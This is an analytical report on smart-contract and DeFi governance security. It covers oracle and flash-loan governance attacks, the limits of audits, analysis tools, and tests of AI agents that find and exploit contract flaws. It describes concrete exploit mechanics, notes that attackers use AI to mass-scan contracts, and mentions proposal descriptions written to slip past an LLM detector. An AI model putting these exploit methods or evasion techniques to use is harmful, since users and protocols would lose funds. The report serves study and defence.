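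Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH, worth $2,200, and borrowed $1,000. At the false price her collateral no longer covered the debt, so anyone could repay about $1 of the loan and take the whole token. She kept the $1,000 but lost the token, a net loss of $1,200. Moonwell was left with $999 of unpaid debt from the loan and no collateral. The liquidator gained $2,199, the sum of the two losses.

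Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that bots began to liquidate borrowers in the same block. The lender's risk manager noticed the error within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped people from borrowing the token at the false price, but the liquidations continued. Nobody could bypass the vote and timelock of five days required to correct the price. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of unpaid loans. Metaverse Post's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) puts the borrowers' net losses at about $2.68 million, spread over roughly 181 people. Under the proposed recovery plan, they would share $310,000 at first and receive the rest from the lender's future revenue.

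A commit message listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the change, which led some commentators to blame the model. The edits that Rekt attributes to the model do not include the faulty price feed, so the commit message does not show that the model made the mistake.

Other developers and an automated tool had reviewed the change, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour. The proposal did install the new oracle contracts, as described. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer quoted by both Protos and Rekt, observed that tests existed but none checked whether the prices were sensible. Comparing the contract's new cbETH price with the market price would have taken a minute.

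### Votes won with borrowed tokens

Unlike the voters at Compound and Moonwell, who wanted their projects to succeed, the attacker who passed a proposal at Beanstalk in April 2022 wanted to take the project's assets. Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to be worth a dollar, let holders of two-thirds of the votes execute a proposal immediately if it had been submitted at least a day earlier. The attacker submitted a proposal and waited a day. Then, in one transaction, the attacker took flash loans of about $1 billion, used them to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, transferred the assets and repaid the loans.

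Beanstalk lost about $181 million, and the attacker kept less than half of it. The day's wait gave other holders time to object, but their objections could not have changed the result. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists the shutdown that followed as an emergency measure by Beanstalk's administrators.

Projects can prevent this attack by counting the tokens that each voter held before the vote began. A flash loan lasts only one transaction, so it adds no votes. Compound's contract already worked this way. But every project that still holds money needs this defence. In December 2025 an attacker used flash-loaned votes to take at least $550,000 from Futureswap, a trading platform that its developers seemed to have abandoned, according to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026).

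Such thefts are rare. Beyer counts five governance attacks between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $206 million, and Beanstalk probably accounts for most of that.

Counting votes by earlier token balances does not stop someone who buys enough tokens and keeps them. The price of control depends on the quorum and on how many other holders vote. In October 2026 Abracadabra, a project that once held over $6 billion, passed a disputed proposal to shut itself down, on the second attempt. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reports that the project had first cut the quorum from 3 billion of its tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. There is no sign that anyone stole anything, but a quorum that cheap offers little protection against someone who wants to steal.

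### What an approval has to cover

What happens when an approved program runs depends on four things:

$$\text{result} = f(\text{code}, \text{other contracts}, \text{settings}, \text{state})$$

The result of a proposal depends on the bytecode that the network executes, the other contracts it calls, settings such as Nomad's trusted list, and the state, meaning every balance and price at that moment. If an approval leaves any of these open, whoever controls it can change the result after the vote. At Tornado Cash, the proposer could still change the code. If a payload calls a proxy, whoever can upgrade that proxy may change the result without changing the proposal.

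The governance contract can tie an approval to the first three by storing a fingerprint of the code, of every contract it calls and of the settings, and refusing to execute the proposal if any of them has changed. Storing only the code's address would not be enough, because different code can later be deployed at the same address, as happened with Tornado Cash. However, even a harmless upgrade to one of the other contracts during the timelock would then require a new vote.

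Nobody can fix the blockchain's state in advance, because it changes with every block. Voters can only set limits on the result, for example that no price may move by more than 10%, and have the execution fail if it exceeds them.

Approvers must also be able to see what they are approving. Nobody altered the transaction after Bybit's employees signed it, but they did not know what they were signing. Readers of the Curve pools' source code saw a lock that the bytecode did not contain. An approver therefore needs to see the effects of the compiled program on a display that the proposer cannot influence.

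Even an approval that meets all these conditions may be a mistake. Compound ran the code its voters had approved, and the source was public. At Beanstalk, the attacker approved the code, so better information would have made no difference.

### Simulations, pauses and checks on the result

Simulation is the most direct way to show voters what a payload will do. Cai and colleagues built a program that examines a project's past transactions to find which functions people use to propose, vote, queue and execute. When a new proposal appears, the program simulates these steps and records every call the payload makes. It can do this while holders can still vote the proposal down. The method worked for 92.7% of active projects and 89.3% of the executed proposals, far more than existing governance platforms covered.

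A language model then compares the recorded actions with the description. When the researchers asked a model only whether the two matched, it missed many discrepancies. It did better when they made it find, for each action, the words in the description that announced it. In tests, it caught 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of the proposals it flagged did contain a mismatch.

Among more than 10,000 executed proposals, the researchers identified 69 that seemed clearly malicious, involving a little over 500 ETH in total. The projects have confirmed nine so far. Another 475 looked careless rather than malicious but also left voters badly informed. An attacker can also write a description to get past the detector. When the researchers simulated attackers who partly knew how the detector worked, it withstood about 80% of the attempts.

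A simulation during the vote would have shown Tornado Cash's voters the harmless program, since that was the code at the address then. To catch the change, someone would have had to repeat the simulation just before execution. Comparing Moonwell's proposal with its description would probably not have revealed the problem either, because every action in the proposal had an honest explanation. A simulation would have helped only if someone had thought to check the price of cbETH in its result.

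Other safeguards let a small group act faster than a vote. Compound's holders have voted on a proposal, cited in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), for a "proposal guardian", a group that can cancel other proposals before they run. Many projects also let certain people pause their contracts. But someone may steal or abuse these powers, and a pause also locks out honest users.

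Elem and Talmon examined 705 exploits and found that measures against a single account or function contained the damage about as well as broader ones, and slightly faster at the median, which supports keeping such powers narrow. A group that could only pause rewards would have been enough at Compound, and a thief who stole its keys could have done little except interrupt payments. At Moonwell, the power to pause liquidations would have helped less, because the bots had done most of the damage before anyone noticed.

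Only a check before or during execution could have prevented Moonwell's loss. Elem and Talmon describe one such system, Phylax's Credible Layer, which Linea, a network built on Ethereum, adopted in January 2026. Developers write rules that forbid certain states. The operator that orders the network's transactions simulates each one first and drops any that would break a rule. Euler's rule is that a healthy account must not become open to liquidation within a single transaction. The attacker's donation in 2023 would have broken this rule.

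Taken literally, Euler's rule would also have blocked Moonwell's proposal, which exposed many healthy accounts at once. But a real fall in the price of ether has the same effect, and a lender that rejected every price update that did this could not liquidate bad loans. The rule would have to exempt ordinary price updates but still check changes to the oracle itself. Elem and Talmon write that the system produces no false alarms by construction, but this is true only if the developers have written the right rules.

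A proposer can also put the check in the payload, which requires no new infrastructure. A failed step undoes the whole transaction, so the last call can test the result. Moonwell's proposal could have ended with a call that compared the new price of cbETH with the old one and failed if they differed by more than 10%. The new price was 99.9% lower, so the old oracle would have stayed in use. The proposer must choose the limit carefully, because a sharp market move between the two readings would also make a sound proposal fail, though the project would then lose only the time it takes to try again.

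## Loss statistics: whether audited and published code is safer

The thefts described so far show how reviewed code can fail, but not how often. People study a contract most closely after someone has emptied it. When an auditor finds a flaw and the developers repair it before launch, there is no theft to write about. A developer therefore can't learn from case reports how much, if at all, an audit would lower the risk.

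Counting how many victims had an audit doesn't settle this either, because the comparison also depends on how many projects had one overall. Suppose 1,000 projects launch in a year, thieves rob 20 of them, and ten of those 20 had an audit. If 800 of the 1,000 projects had an audit, thieves robbed 1.25% of the audited projects (10 of 800) and 5% of the unaudited ones (10 of 200), so the unaudited projects ran four times the risk. If only 200 had an audit, the rates are reversed.

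Behnke (2024) overlooks this in *Halborn's All-Time Top 100 DeFi Hacks Report Summary*, where he argues that audits are vital. He writes for Halborn, which sells audits. His evidence is that audited projects accounted for only 20% of the 100 largest hacks and 14.3% of the losses. Those figures would support his argument if well over 20% of comparable projects had been audited, but he doesn't say how many were.

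### Projects that buy audits are different

Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 DeFi projects that launched between January 2020 and January 2025, 46% of which were audited before launch. About 4% were hacked within six months. Audits look harmful in the simplest comparison. After adjusting for size, type, blockchain and other features, the study found that audited projects had about 36% higher odds of a hack, though this result is only weakly significant.

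The researchers attribute it to selection bias, because developers of risky projects have more reason to buy an audit. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an audit halves the risk for every project, but most lenders buy one and most other projects don't:

| | Hacks among audited projects | Hacks among unaudited projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 20 of 400 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
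| Other projects | 1 of 100 (1%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| All projects | 21 of 500 (4.2%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |

Audited projects do better in each group but worse overall, because most of them are lenders. The real data show a similar pattern. Lenders had roughly four times the odds of a hack, other things being equal, and were also more likely to hire an auditor.

To allow for measurable differences between projects, Landsman and colleagues matched each audited project with an unaudited one that had similar deposits, funding, use of oracles and so on. The audited projects in these pairs had 16% higher odds of a hack, with a margin of error from 18% lower to 62% higher. Audits may therefore have a benefit too small to detect in this data. If the matching removed the bias, audits are unlikely to halve the risk.

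Comparing audited projects with unaudited ones may not show whether audits prevent hacks, because nobody recorded how careful the developers were or how much interest thieves took in a project. The researchers therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that pushes some projects towards an audit but has no other connection with hacks. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had an independent audit. Projects governed by their token holders probably felt this pressure most, and their use of audits rose by about 11 percentage points relative to other projects. If audits prevent hacks, these projects should then have been hacked less often.

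Landsman and colleagues found no significant effect, but this test was very unlikely to detect one. Its margin of error is so wide that the result is consistent both with audits preventing nearly every hack and with audits exposing nearly every project to one. The matched comparison is more informative.

"Any audit" is also a crude category, since it includes everything from automated scans to full reviews, whatever their scope.

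### Large audit firms and bug bounties

The same researchers report better results for "top-tier" firms, which they define as the three with the largest market share, measured by new projects audited over the previous six months. Six firms qualified at some point: CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist. Trail of Bits, which came closest to finding Balancer's flaw, never qualified, so it would count as bottom-tier.

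An audit firm's market share may still be some evidence of its quality. Landsman and colleagues found that in the three months after a client was hacked, an audit firm lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share, roughly a fifth of the average firm's share. After six months they could no longer detect a loss.

In the simple comparison, clients of top-tier audit firms had higher odds of a hack than unaudited projects. Among audited projects, after correcting for the decision to hire an auditor, the researchers found no significant difference between clients of top-tier firms and clients of other firms. The favourable results come from estimates that use two instrumental variables.

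The first is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues argue that it let developers with public code on GitHub check more of their own work, so they had less need of an expensive audit firm. These projects became about 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm, and the analysis implies that they suffered more hacks as a result.

Taken literally, the estimate means a top-tier audit would cut a 4% risk to about 0.03%, which is hard to believe. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network, which lost $600 million in August 2021. The paper also states that top-tier audits reduced the size of losses in this analysis, but that estimate is barely larger than its standard error, so it isn't statistically significant.

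The second instrument uses differences between blockchains in how many projects were governed by token holders, who may provide some of the scrutiny that a top-tier firm would. The result again favours top-tier firms, this time for losses as well. But it covers only 192 projects, of which about eight would have been hacked at the average rate, so one or two more hacks could easily change the result.

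In a simple comparison, a project's risk of a hack was 0.4 percentage points lower in months when it ran a bug bounty. However, nearly 80% of the hacks happened within 180 days of launch, and only 4% of projects had a bounty before launch. Many projects also started one after a hack. These patterns would make months with a bounty look safer even if bounty hunters never found anything, and the paper doesn't list project age among its controls.

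Landsman and colleagues tried to solve this by using the ChatGPT release again, because projects with public code also became more likely to run bounties after it. They estimate that a bounty lowers the risk of a hack by 28 percentage points, but a typical project's risk can't fall that far because it starts at about 4%.

Both analyses also rely on the same event, the release of ChatGPT. If projects with public code changed both their auditors and their bounties after it, neither analysis can separate the effects of the two changes. The analysis of auditors can favour top-tier firms only if these projects suffered more hacks after the release, while the analysis of bounties can favour bounties only if they suffered fewer. Both may be true because the samples differ, but the evidence for top-tier firms and bounties is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

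### Where the stolen money went

Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, compared the flaws that auditors report with the ones that thieves use. He collected 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 firms, and 218 thefts totaling $7.76 billion from Rekt's archive. Both sets cover January 2022 to March 2026.

| Cause | Thefts | Share of losses | Share of audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|
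| Stolen private keys | 45 | 24.4% | negligible |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | 19.5% | negligible |
| Access control (who may call a function) | 30 | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Manipulated prices or oracles | 43 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Bridges between blockchains | 4 | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Errors of logic | 37 | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Overflow and other arithmetic | 7 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
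| Flash loans | 5 | 3.4% | not listed |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Compromised suppliers | 7 | 3.1% | negligible |
| Governance attacks | 5 | 2.7% | not listed |

About half of the losses (49.6%) came through people, keys, suppliers or governance, all of which lie mostly outside a contract audit.

The exact share depends on some doubtful choices. In March 2022 thieves took $624 million from the Ronin bridge with keys stolen from five of its nine validators. Beyer discusses this theft under human causes, but his 2022 total for those causes is $502 million, so he can't have included it. Including it raises the share for the whole period to about 58%.

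Beyer probably counted Ronin under access control, the only plausible category with losses large enough to include it. If so, excluding Ronin would cut that category's losses from $994 million to $370 million. Beyer notes that access control is the only category in the top four for both findings and losses. Without Ronin, it would fall to sixth for losses, and no category would be in the top four for both.

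Beyer's total includes $2.28 billion lost at centralised exchanges, companies that hold customers' cryptocurrency much as a bank holds deposits. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* leaves exchanges out of its comparison of blockchains because, at Bybit for instance, the failure was in the company's own custody and approval process. Without exchanges, but with Ronin, people, keys, suppliers and governance would account for a smaller share of the losses, though still at least 40%.

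Security firms agree that flaws in code have become a smaller part of the problem. In Halborn's *Breaking Down the Top 50 DeFi Hacks*, which covers the years up to 2022, attackers exploited a contract flaw in nearly 47% of cases. Hacken puts losses in 2025 at about $4 billion, of which faulty contract logic caused $512 million. QuillAudits' *Quill Ledger* (2026) attributes 82.7% of losses in the first half of 2026 to stolen keys and bridges. Beyer's figures show the share of human causes rising from 17% in 2022 to between 66% and 75% in each of the next three years. Including Ronin would raise the 2022 figure to 39%, so the increase is smaller than it looks.

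Such percentages also depend heavily on a few events. The eight largest thefts in Beyer's data make up half of the losses, and Bybit alone makes up 18%. According to Hacken (2025), Cetus accounted for $223 million of the $263 million lost to contract flaws in the first half of 2025.

Counts of thefts are no more reliable, because trackers have different rules for what to include. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Immunefi counted 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, while QuillAudits counted 87. Their total losses were still close, at $972 million and $935 million, because small thefts add little money.

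In Beyer's table, logic errors make up 14.6% of auditors' findings but only 3.8% of the losses. Auditors may be looking for the wrong things, but successful audits could also produce this gap, because an error that auditors find and developers fix can't lead to a theft. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many of the reported errors thieves would have exploited if nobody had fixed them.

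Reentrancy accounts for 2.1% of findings and 3.3% of losses. It is no longer a leading cause, but 14 thefts in just over four years is a lot for a flaw that auditors know well.

In Beyer's figures, the share of serious findings fell each year, from 22.7% in 2022 to 15.0% in 2025. Developers may have made fewer serious mistakes, or auditors may have published more minor findings. Beyer nevertheless writes that the share stayed between 15% and 17% in every complete year, and concludes that code review faces about the same problem as in 2022.

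### How many victims had an audit

Of the 218 victims, 105 (48%) had at least one public audit, and those 105 lost about $4.3 billion, or 55% of the total. Excluding Bybit, their share of the losses would be about 45%.

Beyer's victims aren't comparable to the full set of projects in the data of Landsman and colleagues, so the similar audit rates, 48% and 46%, don't show that audits make no difference. Beyer's victims include exchanges, and they tend to be rich because thieves prefer rich targets. Rich projects can afford audits more easily.

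Beyer's explanation is that most audited victims lost money in ways an audit doesn't cover. He says this was true of nine of the twelve largest, though his list supports only eight. The other four, including Euler and Nomad, had flaws in their contracts. One of the eight, BNB Bridge, also lost its $586 million through faulty code, but that code was in the blockchain's infrastructure rather than the audited contract.

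The list leaves out Cetus, although three firms had audited it and its loss would have ranked third. It also leaves out Balancer, which four firms had audited and which lost about $121 million. Adding both would push out two smaller thefts that also came from contract flaws. Such flaws would therefore still account for eight of the twelve thefts, but their share of the money stolen would rise from 16% to 21%.

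Beyer's main conclusion therefore still holds. He also says that where a contract flaw was the direct cause, the audited code differed identifiably from the vulnerable code. Cetus may not fit that claim, because its developers said auditors had reviewed the faulty library. As an audit firm's employee, Beyer has an interest in the explanation that the flaw was outside the audit, and leaving out two prominent audited victims makes that explanation look slightly stronger than it is.

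Halborn gives a very different figure in its study of the 100 largest hacks between 2014 and 2024, where only 20% of the victims had an audit. The difference seems to come mainly from the definition of "audited". Beyer counts any project that had a public audit, whatever the audit covered. In the previous edition of its study, Halborn classed 20% of the victims as audited and 39% as unaudited, which leaves 41% in neither group.

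Halborn's excerpt on the 50 largest hacks suggests that many of the missing 41% were attacks outside the scope of an audit. It reports that 34% of attacks hit unaudited contracts and another 38% fell outside an audit's scope. If all of the missing 41% had some kind of audit, Beyer's rule would count 61% of Halborn's victims as audited instead of 20%. Beyer's own figure of 48% is well within that range. Halborn's study also goes back to years when audits were rare. Landsman and colleagues report that there were still only a handful of audit firms in 2020.

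All of these figures cover contracts that attackers exploited, but most vulnerable contracts are never exploited. Beyer cites *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* by Perez and Livshits (2021), who examined 23,327 contracts that six analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and a small number of contracts held most of the money at risk.

A contract with a serious flaw can therefore survive for years because it holds too little money to attract a thief. A clean record is weak evidence of sound code, especially while a project is still small. The figure is also from 2021, when searching thousands of contracts for a profitable flaw took more work than it does now. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI tools to scan old contracts in bulk and lists 33 such thefts on BNB Chain alone, most of them small.

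### Published and unpublished code

Published source code helps auditors and thieves alike, so it isn't obvious that publishing makes a contract safer. Developers who keep their source private hope that thieves won't bother with the bytecode.

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2026 that keeping source code unpublished no longer protects contracts well. Attackers had taken at least $36.7 million in six months from projects whose contracts had no verified source, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Language models can now analyse decompiled bytecode (bytecode converted back into something resembling source code), and attackers can use them to search thousands of contracts for the most profitable targets.

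Honest researchers could use the same tools, but they have less reason to. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* explains that many bounty programmes exclude contracts with unpublished source, so a researcher who reports a flaw in one may earn nothing, while a thief can take whatever the contract holds. If this is right, keeping the source private now deters honest researchers more than thieves.

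Nearly three-quarters of the money in the Chainalysis figure came from one victim, Truebit, in January 2026. Truebit's contract sold tokens for ether and bought them back. The price should have risen with the number of tokens, but for a very large order the calculation exceeded the largest number the contract could hold, and the price came out as zero. Rekt's *Truebit* describes how the attacker created billions of tokens for almost nothing, sold them back to the contract, and repeated this with larger amounts, five times in one transaction. The Record puts the loss at 8,535 ether, or $26.44 million.

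The flaw had been on Ethereum since 2021, almost five years, and anyone looking for it had to start from the bytecode. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* adds that the developers had used version 0.5.3 of Solidity, which did not check for overflows automatically. If the source had been public, a bounty hunter who noticed the old version would have known to check for overflows.

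The Truebit theft shows that keeping source code private doesn't keep thieves out, but not that publishing it would have prevented the loss. Balancer's flaw was in public code for four years, with a comment beside it. Truebit's contract was also old, and Beosin's account suggests that attackers were searching for old contracts whether or not their source was public.

Comparing the risks requires knowing how much money is in contracts with unpublished source. A rough calculation can start from QuillAudits' figures, which leave about $162 million in losses for the first half of 2026 after excluding stolen keys and bridges. If that total covers the same thefts and months as the Chainalysis figure, contracts with unpublished source account for about 23% of it. At that share, a dollar in them was more than five times as likely to be stolen as a dollar elsewhere if they held 5% of all the money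 in contracts, but less than half as likely if they held 40%. BeInCrypto says that most major projects publish their source, which suggests the lower share, but it gives no number.

Landsman and colleagues come closest to a real comparison, because they recorded which projects had public code on GitHub before launch. That differs from having verified source, which a project can publish without using GitHub. They found no significant link between public GitHub code and hacks. But only about 7% of the projects had such code, and the margin of error runs from a third to nearly ten times the odds of a hack for projects without it.

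## Tests of tools, human auditors and AI reviewers

Loss statistics cover only the flaws that thieves found, so they can't show how many a reviewer missed. Controlled tests give a better estimate, because researchers start with code whose flaws they already know and check which ones a reviewer finds. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a detection, which can range from a warning of the right type to a working program that takes the money.

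### Conventional tools

Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, ran five open-source tools on the victims' contracts from 127 attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion in total. They took the attacks from the incidents Zhou and colleagues had collected, and gave each tool up to an hour per contract. A tool succeeded if it reported the flaw the attacker had used, and two researchers checked each success by hand.

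The tools caught 11 of the 127 attacks, about 9%. Preventing those would have saved about $150 million, or 6% of the money lost. All 11 were reentrancy attacks. Slither, which searches source code for known patterns of error, found all of them, and the other four tools together found only one.

The tools could not have caught most of the attacks, because only 32 involved a type of flaw that any of the five looks for. They had no rule for the two most common causes, missing checks and manipulated prices. Whether a check is missing depends on what the contract is for, which a general tool has no information about.

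Slither reported 69 other reentrancy problems. Chaliasos and colleagues didn't investigate these, but they think most such reports were false or harmless, since thieves had a strong incentive to find real flaws in contracts that held millions of dollars.

The test's main weakness is that, like the case reports, it leaves out flaws that developers found with a tool and fixed before launch. The 9% therefore probably understates how useful the tools are.

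The same researchers surveyed 27 developers and 22 auditors. About three-quarters of the auditors spent at most a fifth of their time on tools, and 38% didn't find them useful. Auditors cared more about avoiding false alarms, because they have to check each one, while developers cared more about missed flaws. Only 10% of the developers and 16% of the auditors contacted replied, so these figures are rough.

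Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, studied 516 flaws from 2021 and 2022, most of them from public audit contests. An outside user could exploit 385 of these. The researchers didn't run most of the 37 published tools they considered. They assumed that each tool would detect every flaw of the types it covered. Even so, about 80% of the flaws were of types that no tool covered.

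They sorted these flaws into seven types: manipulated prices, accounting errors, identifiers that aren't unique, related records that aren't updated together, unguarded routes to restricted functions, processes that interfere with one another, and mistakes specific to one contract.

A mistake of the last type was in the token of a project called Redacted Cartel. Holders could allow someone else to spend some of their tokens, and the function for spending them did this:

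```
function transferFrom(owner, recipient, amount):
    require allowance[owner][caller] >= amount
    allowance[owner][caller] = allowance[owner][recipient] - amount
    move amount from owner to recipient
```

The second line of the function should subtract the amount from the caller's allowance, but it uses the recipient's allowance instead. Suppose Alice has allowed Bob to spend 10 of her tokens, and Eve asks the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob. Eve's allowance is zero, which is enough to move zero tokens. The contract then sets her allowance to Bob's 10 minus zero, so she can spend 10 of Alice's tokens. Several audits missed the flaw before an outsider reported it and earned a $560,000 bounty.

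Another of their examples, a voting contract, has an unguarded route to a restricted function. Holders support a new owner by sending tokens through a function called "vote", which closes after two days. A function called "end" then counts the tokens in the contract and appoints the new owner if they exceed half of all tokens. But anyone can send tokens to the contract by an ordinary transfer, which has no deadline. An attacker can propose himself, wait until voting closes, borrow the tokens he still needs with a flash loan, transfer them to the contract and call "end". As owner, he can withdraw all the locked tokens and repay the loan.

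Tools can do more if a person tells them what to check. Groce, Feist and colleagues (2019), in *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts*, classified 246 findings from 23 audits by Trail of Bits, where most of the researchers worked. They judged whether a tool could plausibly have made each finding, assuming a skilled user wrote suitable invariants and tolerated false alarms. Under those assumptions, tools could have made just over half of the findings, including 21 of the 27 that were both severe and easy to exploit.

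Auditors used tools in 21 of the 23 real audits, but the reports credited tools with only four findings. The estimate of one half is an upper limit, because nobody wrote or tested the invariants. However, a separate team reached almost the same estimate for the public reports of two other audit firms.

### How often auditors find the same flaws

In public audit contests, such as those on Code4rena, many auditors separately examine the same code and compete for a prize pool. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) reports that the platform has run more than 450 of these audits. Judges decide which reports are valid, and auditors earn less for a flaw if more people report it.

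Zhang and colleagues counted how many auditors had reported each exploitable flaw in 113 contests, each lasting three to seven days.

| Auditors who reported the flaw | Flaws that tools cover | Flaws beyond the tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 2 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 to 5 | 8% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 11% | 9% |

More than half of the flaws were found by only one auditor. If that auditor had skipped the contest, the project might well have launched with the flaw. The table can't include flaws that nobody reported, and there were probably many of those. The counts are only a rough measure of difficulty, because they also depend on how many auditors took part and how skilled they were.

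A second audit adds most when the two auditors miss different things. Suppose a contract has 100 flaws and each auditor finds half of them. If their misses are independent, two auditors together miss 25 flaws, and six miss only one or two:

$$100 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 1.6$$

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 flaws require knowledge that none of the auditors has. Each auditor finds 50 of the other 60, so each still finds half of the total. But six auditors together now miss 40 flaws instead of one or two.

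Comparing the auditors' reports doesn't reveal this. If two auditors each find 50 of the 60 familiar flaws at random, about 42 flaws will be in both reports. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They multiply the sizes of two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. The same calculation here gives 50 times 50 divided by 42, or about 60, which is the right count of familiar flaws but leaves out the other 40.

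Price manipulation may be a real example of a shared blind spot. Among the flaws that the tools could not detect, it accounted for 34% of those in real exploits but only 6% of those in the contests. Of the 16 price manipulation flaws in the contests, three-quarters were each found by only one participant. That was the highest share for any type of flaw, though the sample is small.

### AI systems that find, repair and exploit flaws

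The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an early test in which GPT-4 and Claude each correctly identified the type of flaw in 40% of 52 exploited contracts, but also reported flaws that did not exist. More recent tests use agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. These tests also have separate tasks for finding, repairing and exploiting a flaw.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a test of whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts. The test used 405 contracts that attackers had stolen from between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to write a program that made a profit. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts.

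The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts, so the researchers also reported results for later thefts separately. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers robbed after its training data ended, taking a simulated $3.7 million. Every contract in the test had a flaw that someone had already exploited, so the test can't measure false alarms.

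The researchers then ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, but nobody knows how many the models missed. One flaw was in a function for estimating a user's rewards. The developers forgot to make it read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens.

EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. It contains about 120 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them Code4rena contests. To find a flaw, an agent must describe the one that the human auditors reported, and another language model judges whether the description matches. To repair a flaw, the agent must change the code so that the attack fails but the project's own tests still pass. To exploit one, it must take money from the contract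 on a test blockchain.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the tasks of finding and exploiting flaws with more models and added 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 real attacks. Its agents started from a contract's address on the blockchain, and in about a fifth of cases they had only the bytecode. For a flaw to count as found, an agent had to name the faulty function and the type of flaw.

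The table gives the best score for each task. The EVMbench figures are from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

| Test | Finding | Repairing | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, attacks after training | not tested | not tested | 65% |
| EVMbench | 45.6% | 41.5% | 72% |
| Peng and colleagues, new attacks | 65% | not tested | 0% |
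| Huang and colleagues | 37.5% | 23.4% | 43.7% |

EVMbench used only a selected group of flaws for the exploiting task, which may make exploiting a flaw look easier than finding one. An exploiting agent can also safely assume that a flaw exists and check whether the money has moved, while an agent looking for flaws can't tell when it has found them all. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) notes that agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw.

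The exploit scores range from 0% to 72% mainly because the agents received different amounts of help. Xiao and colleagues gave theirs a million starting coins, a tool for finding the best trades and eight attempts. Huang and colleagues told their agent which function was faulty and scored it by the average share of the original thief's profit it obtained. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, and their agents had to work out how the target depended on other contracts and obtain the tokens they needed. None of the five models they tried made a profit from any of the 22 attacks.

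The rankings weren't stable either. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on EVMbench's flaws but last on the new attacks. Peng and colleagues also found that changing the software around a model could change its score by up to five percentage points. Most of their figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The tests also provide evidence that AI models share blind spots. Eight versions of five models looked for the 22 new flaws, and all eight missed the same four. If the models' misses had been independent, their individual scores imply that even with only five agents, one for each model, an average of about 0.6 flaws would have been missed by all of them. Among EVMbench's older flaws, every agent missed a rounding error in code from Abracadabra, the same general kind of mistake as Balancer's. In another project, no agent found either of two flaws in how the code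 checked signatures, and Claude Opus 4.6 described part of the faulty mechanism as secure.

The newest models in Huang and colleagues' test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones now exist. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a step change in turning flaws into complete attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 100% on a test called ExploitBench. Skill at attacking other software may not carry over fully to contracts, but Xiao and colleagues argue that both kinds of attack need similar core skills. The scores in the table therefore probably understate what current models can do.

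### False alarms and wrong answers in the tests

EVMbench scores an agent on how many known flaws it finds and does not deduct points for false reports. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a flaw the human auditors missed. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent that reports 20 findings, only three of them real, creates more work than it saves.

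The false-alarm rate can be very high. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026), researchers put mistakes into contracts and had a language model look for them. It located many, but also flagged 80% of the contracts that the researchers hadn't altered. Some of those may have had real flaws, but most probably didn't.

*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) combines both kinds of error in one figure. The usual formula is

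$$J = \text{share of faulty contracts flagged} - \text{share of sound contracts flagged}$$

A reviewer who guesses at random scores about zero, and a perfect one scores 1. A model that flags 80% of sound contracts can't score above 0.2, even if it catches every faulty one. If such a model reviewed 100 contracts, 10 of them faulty, it would flag all 10 but also 72 of the 90 sound ones, so only about one warning in eight would be right.

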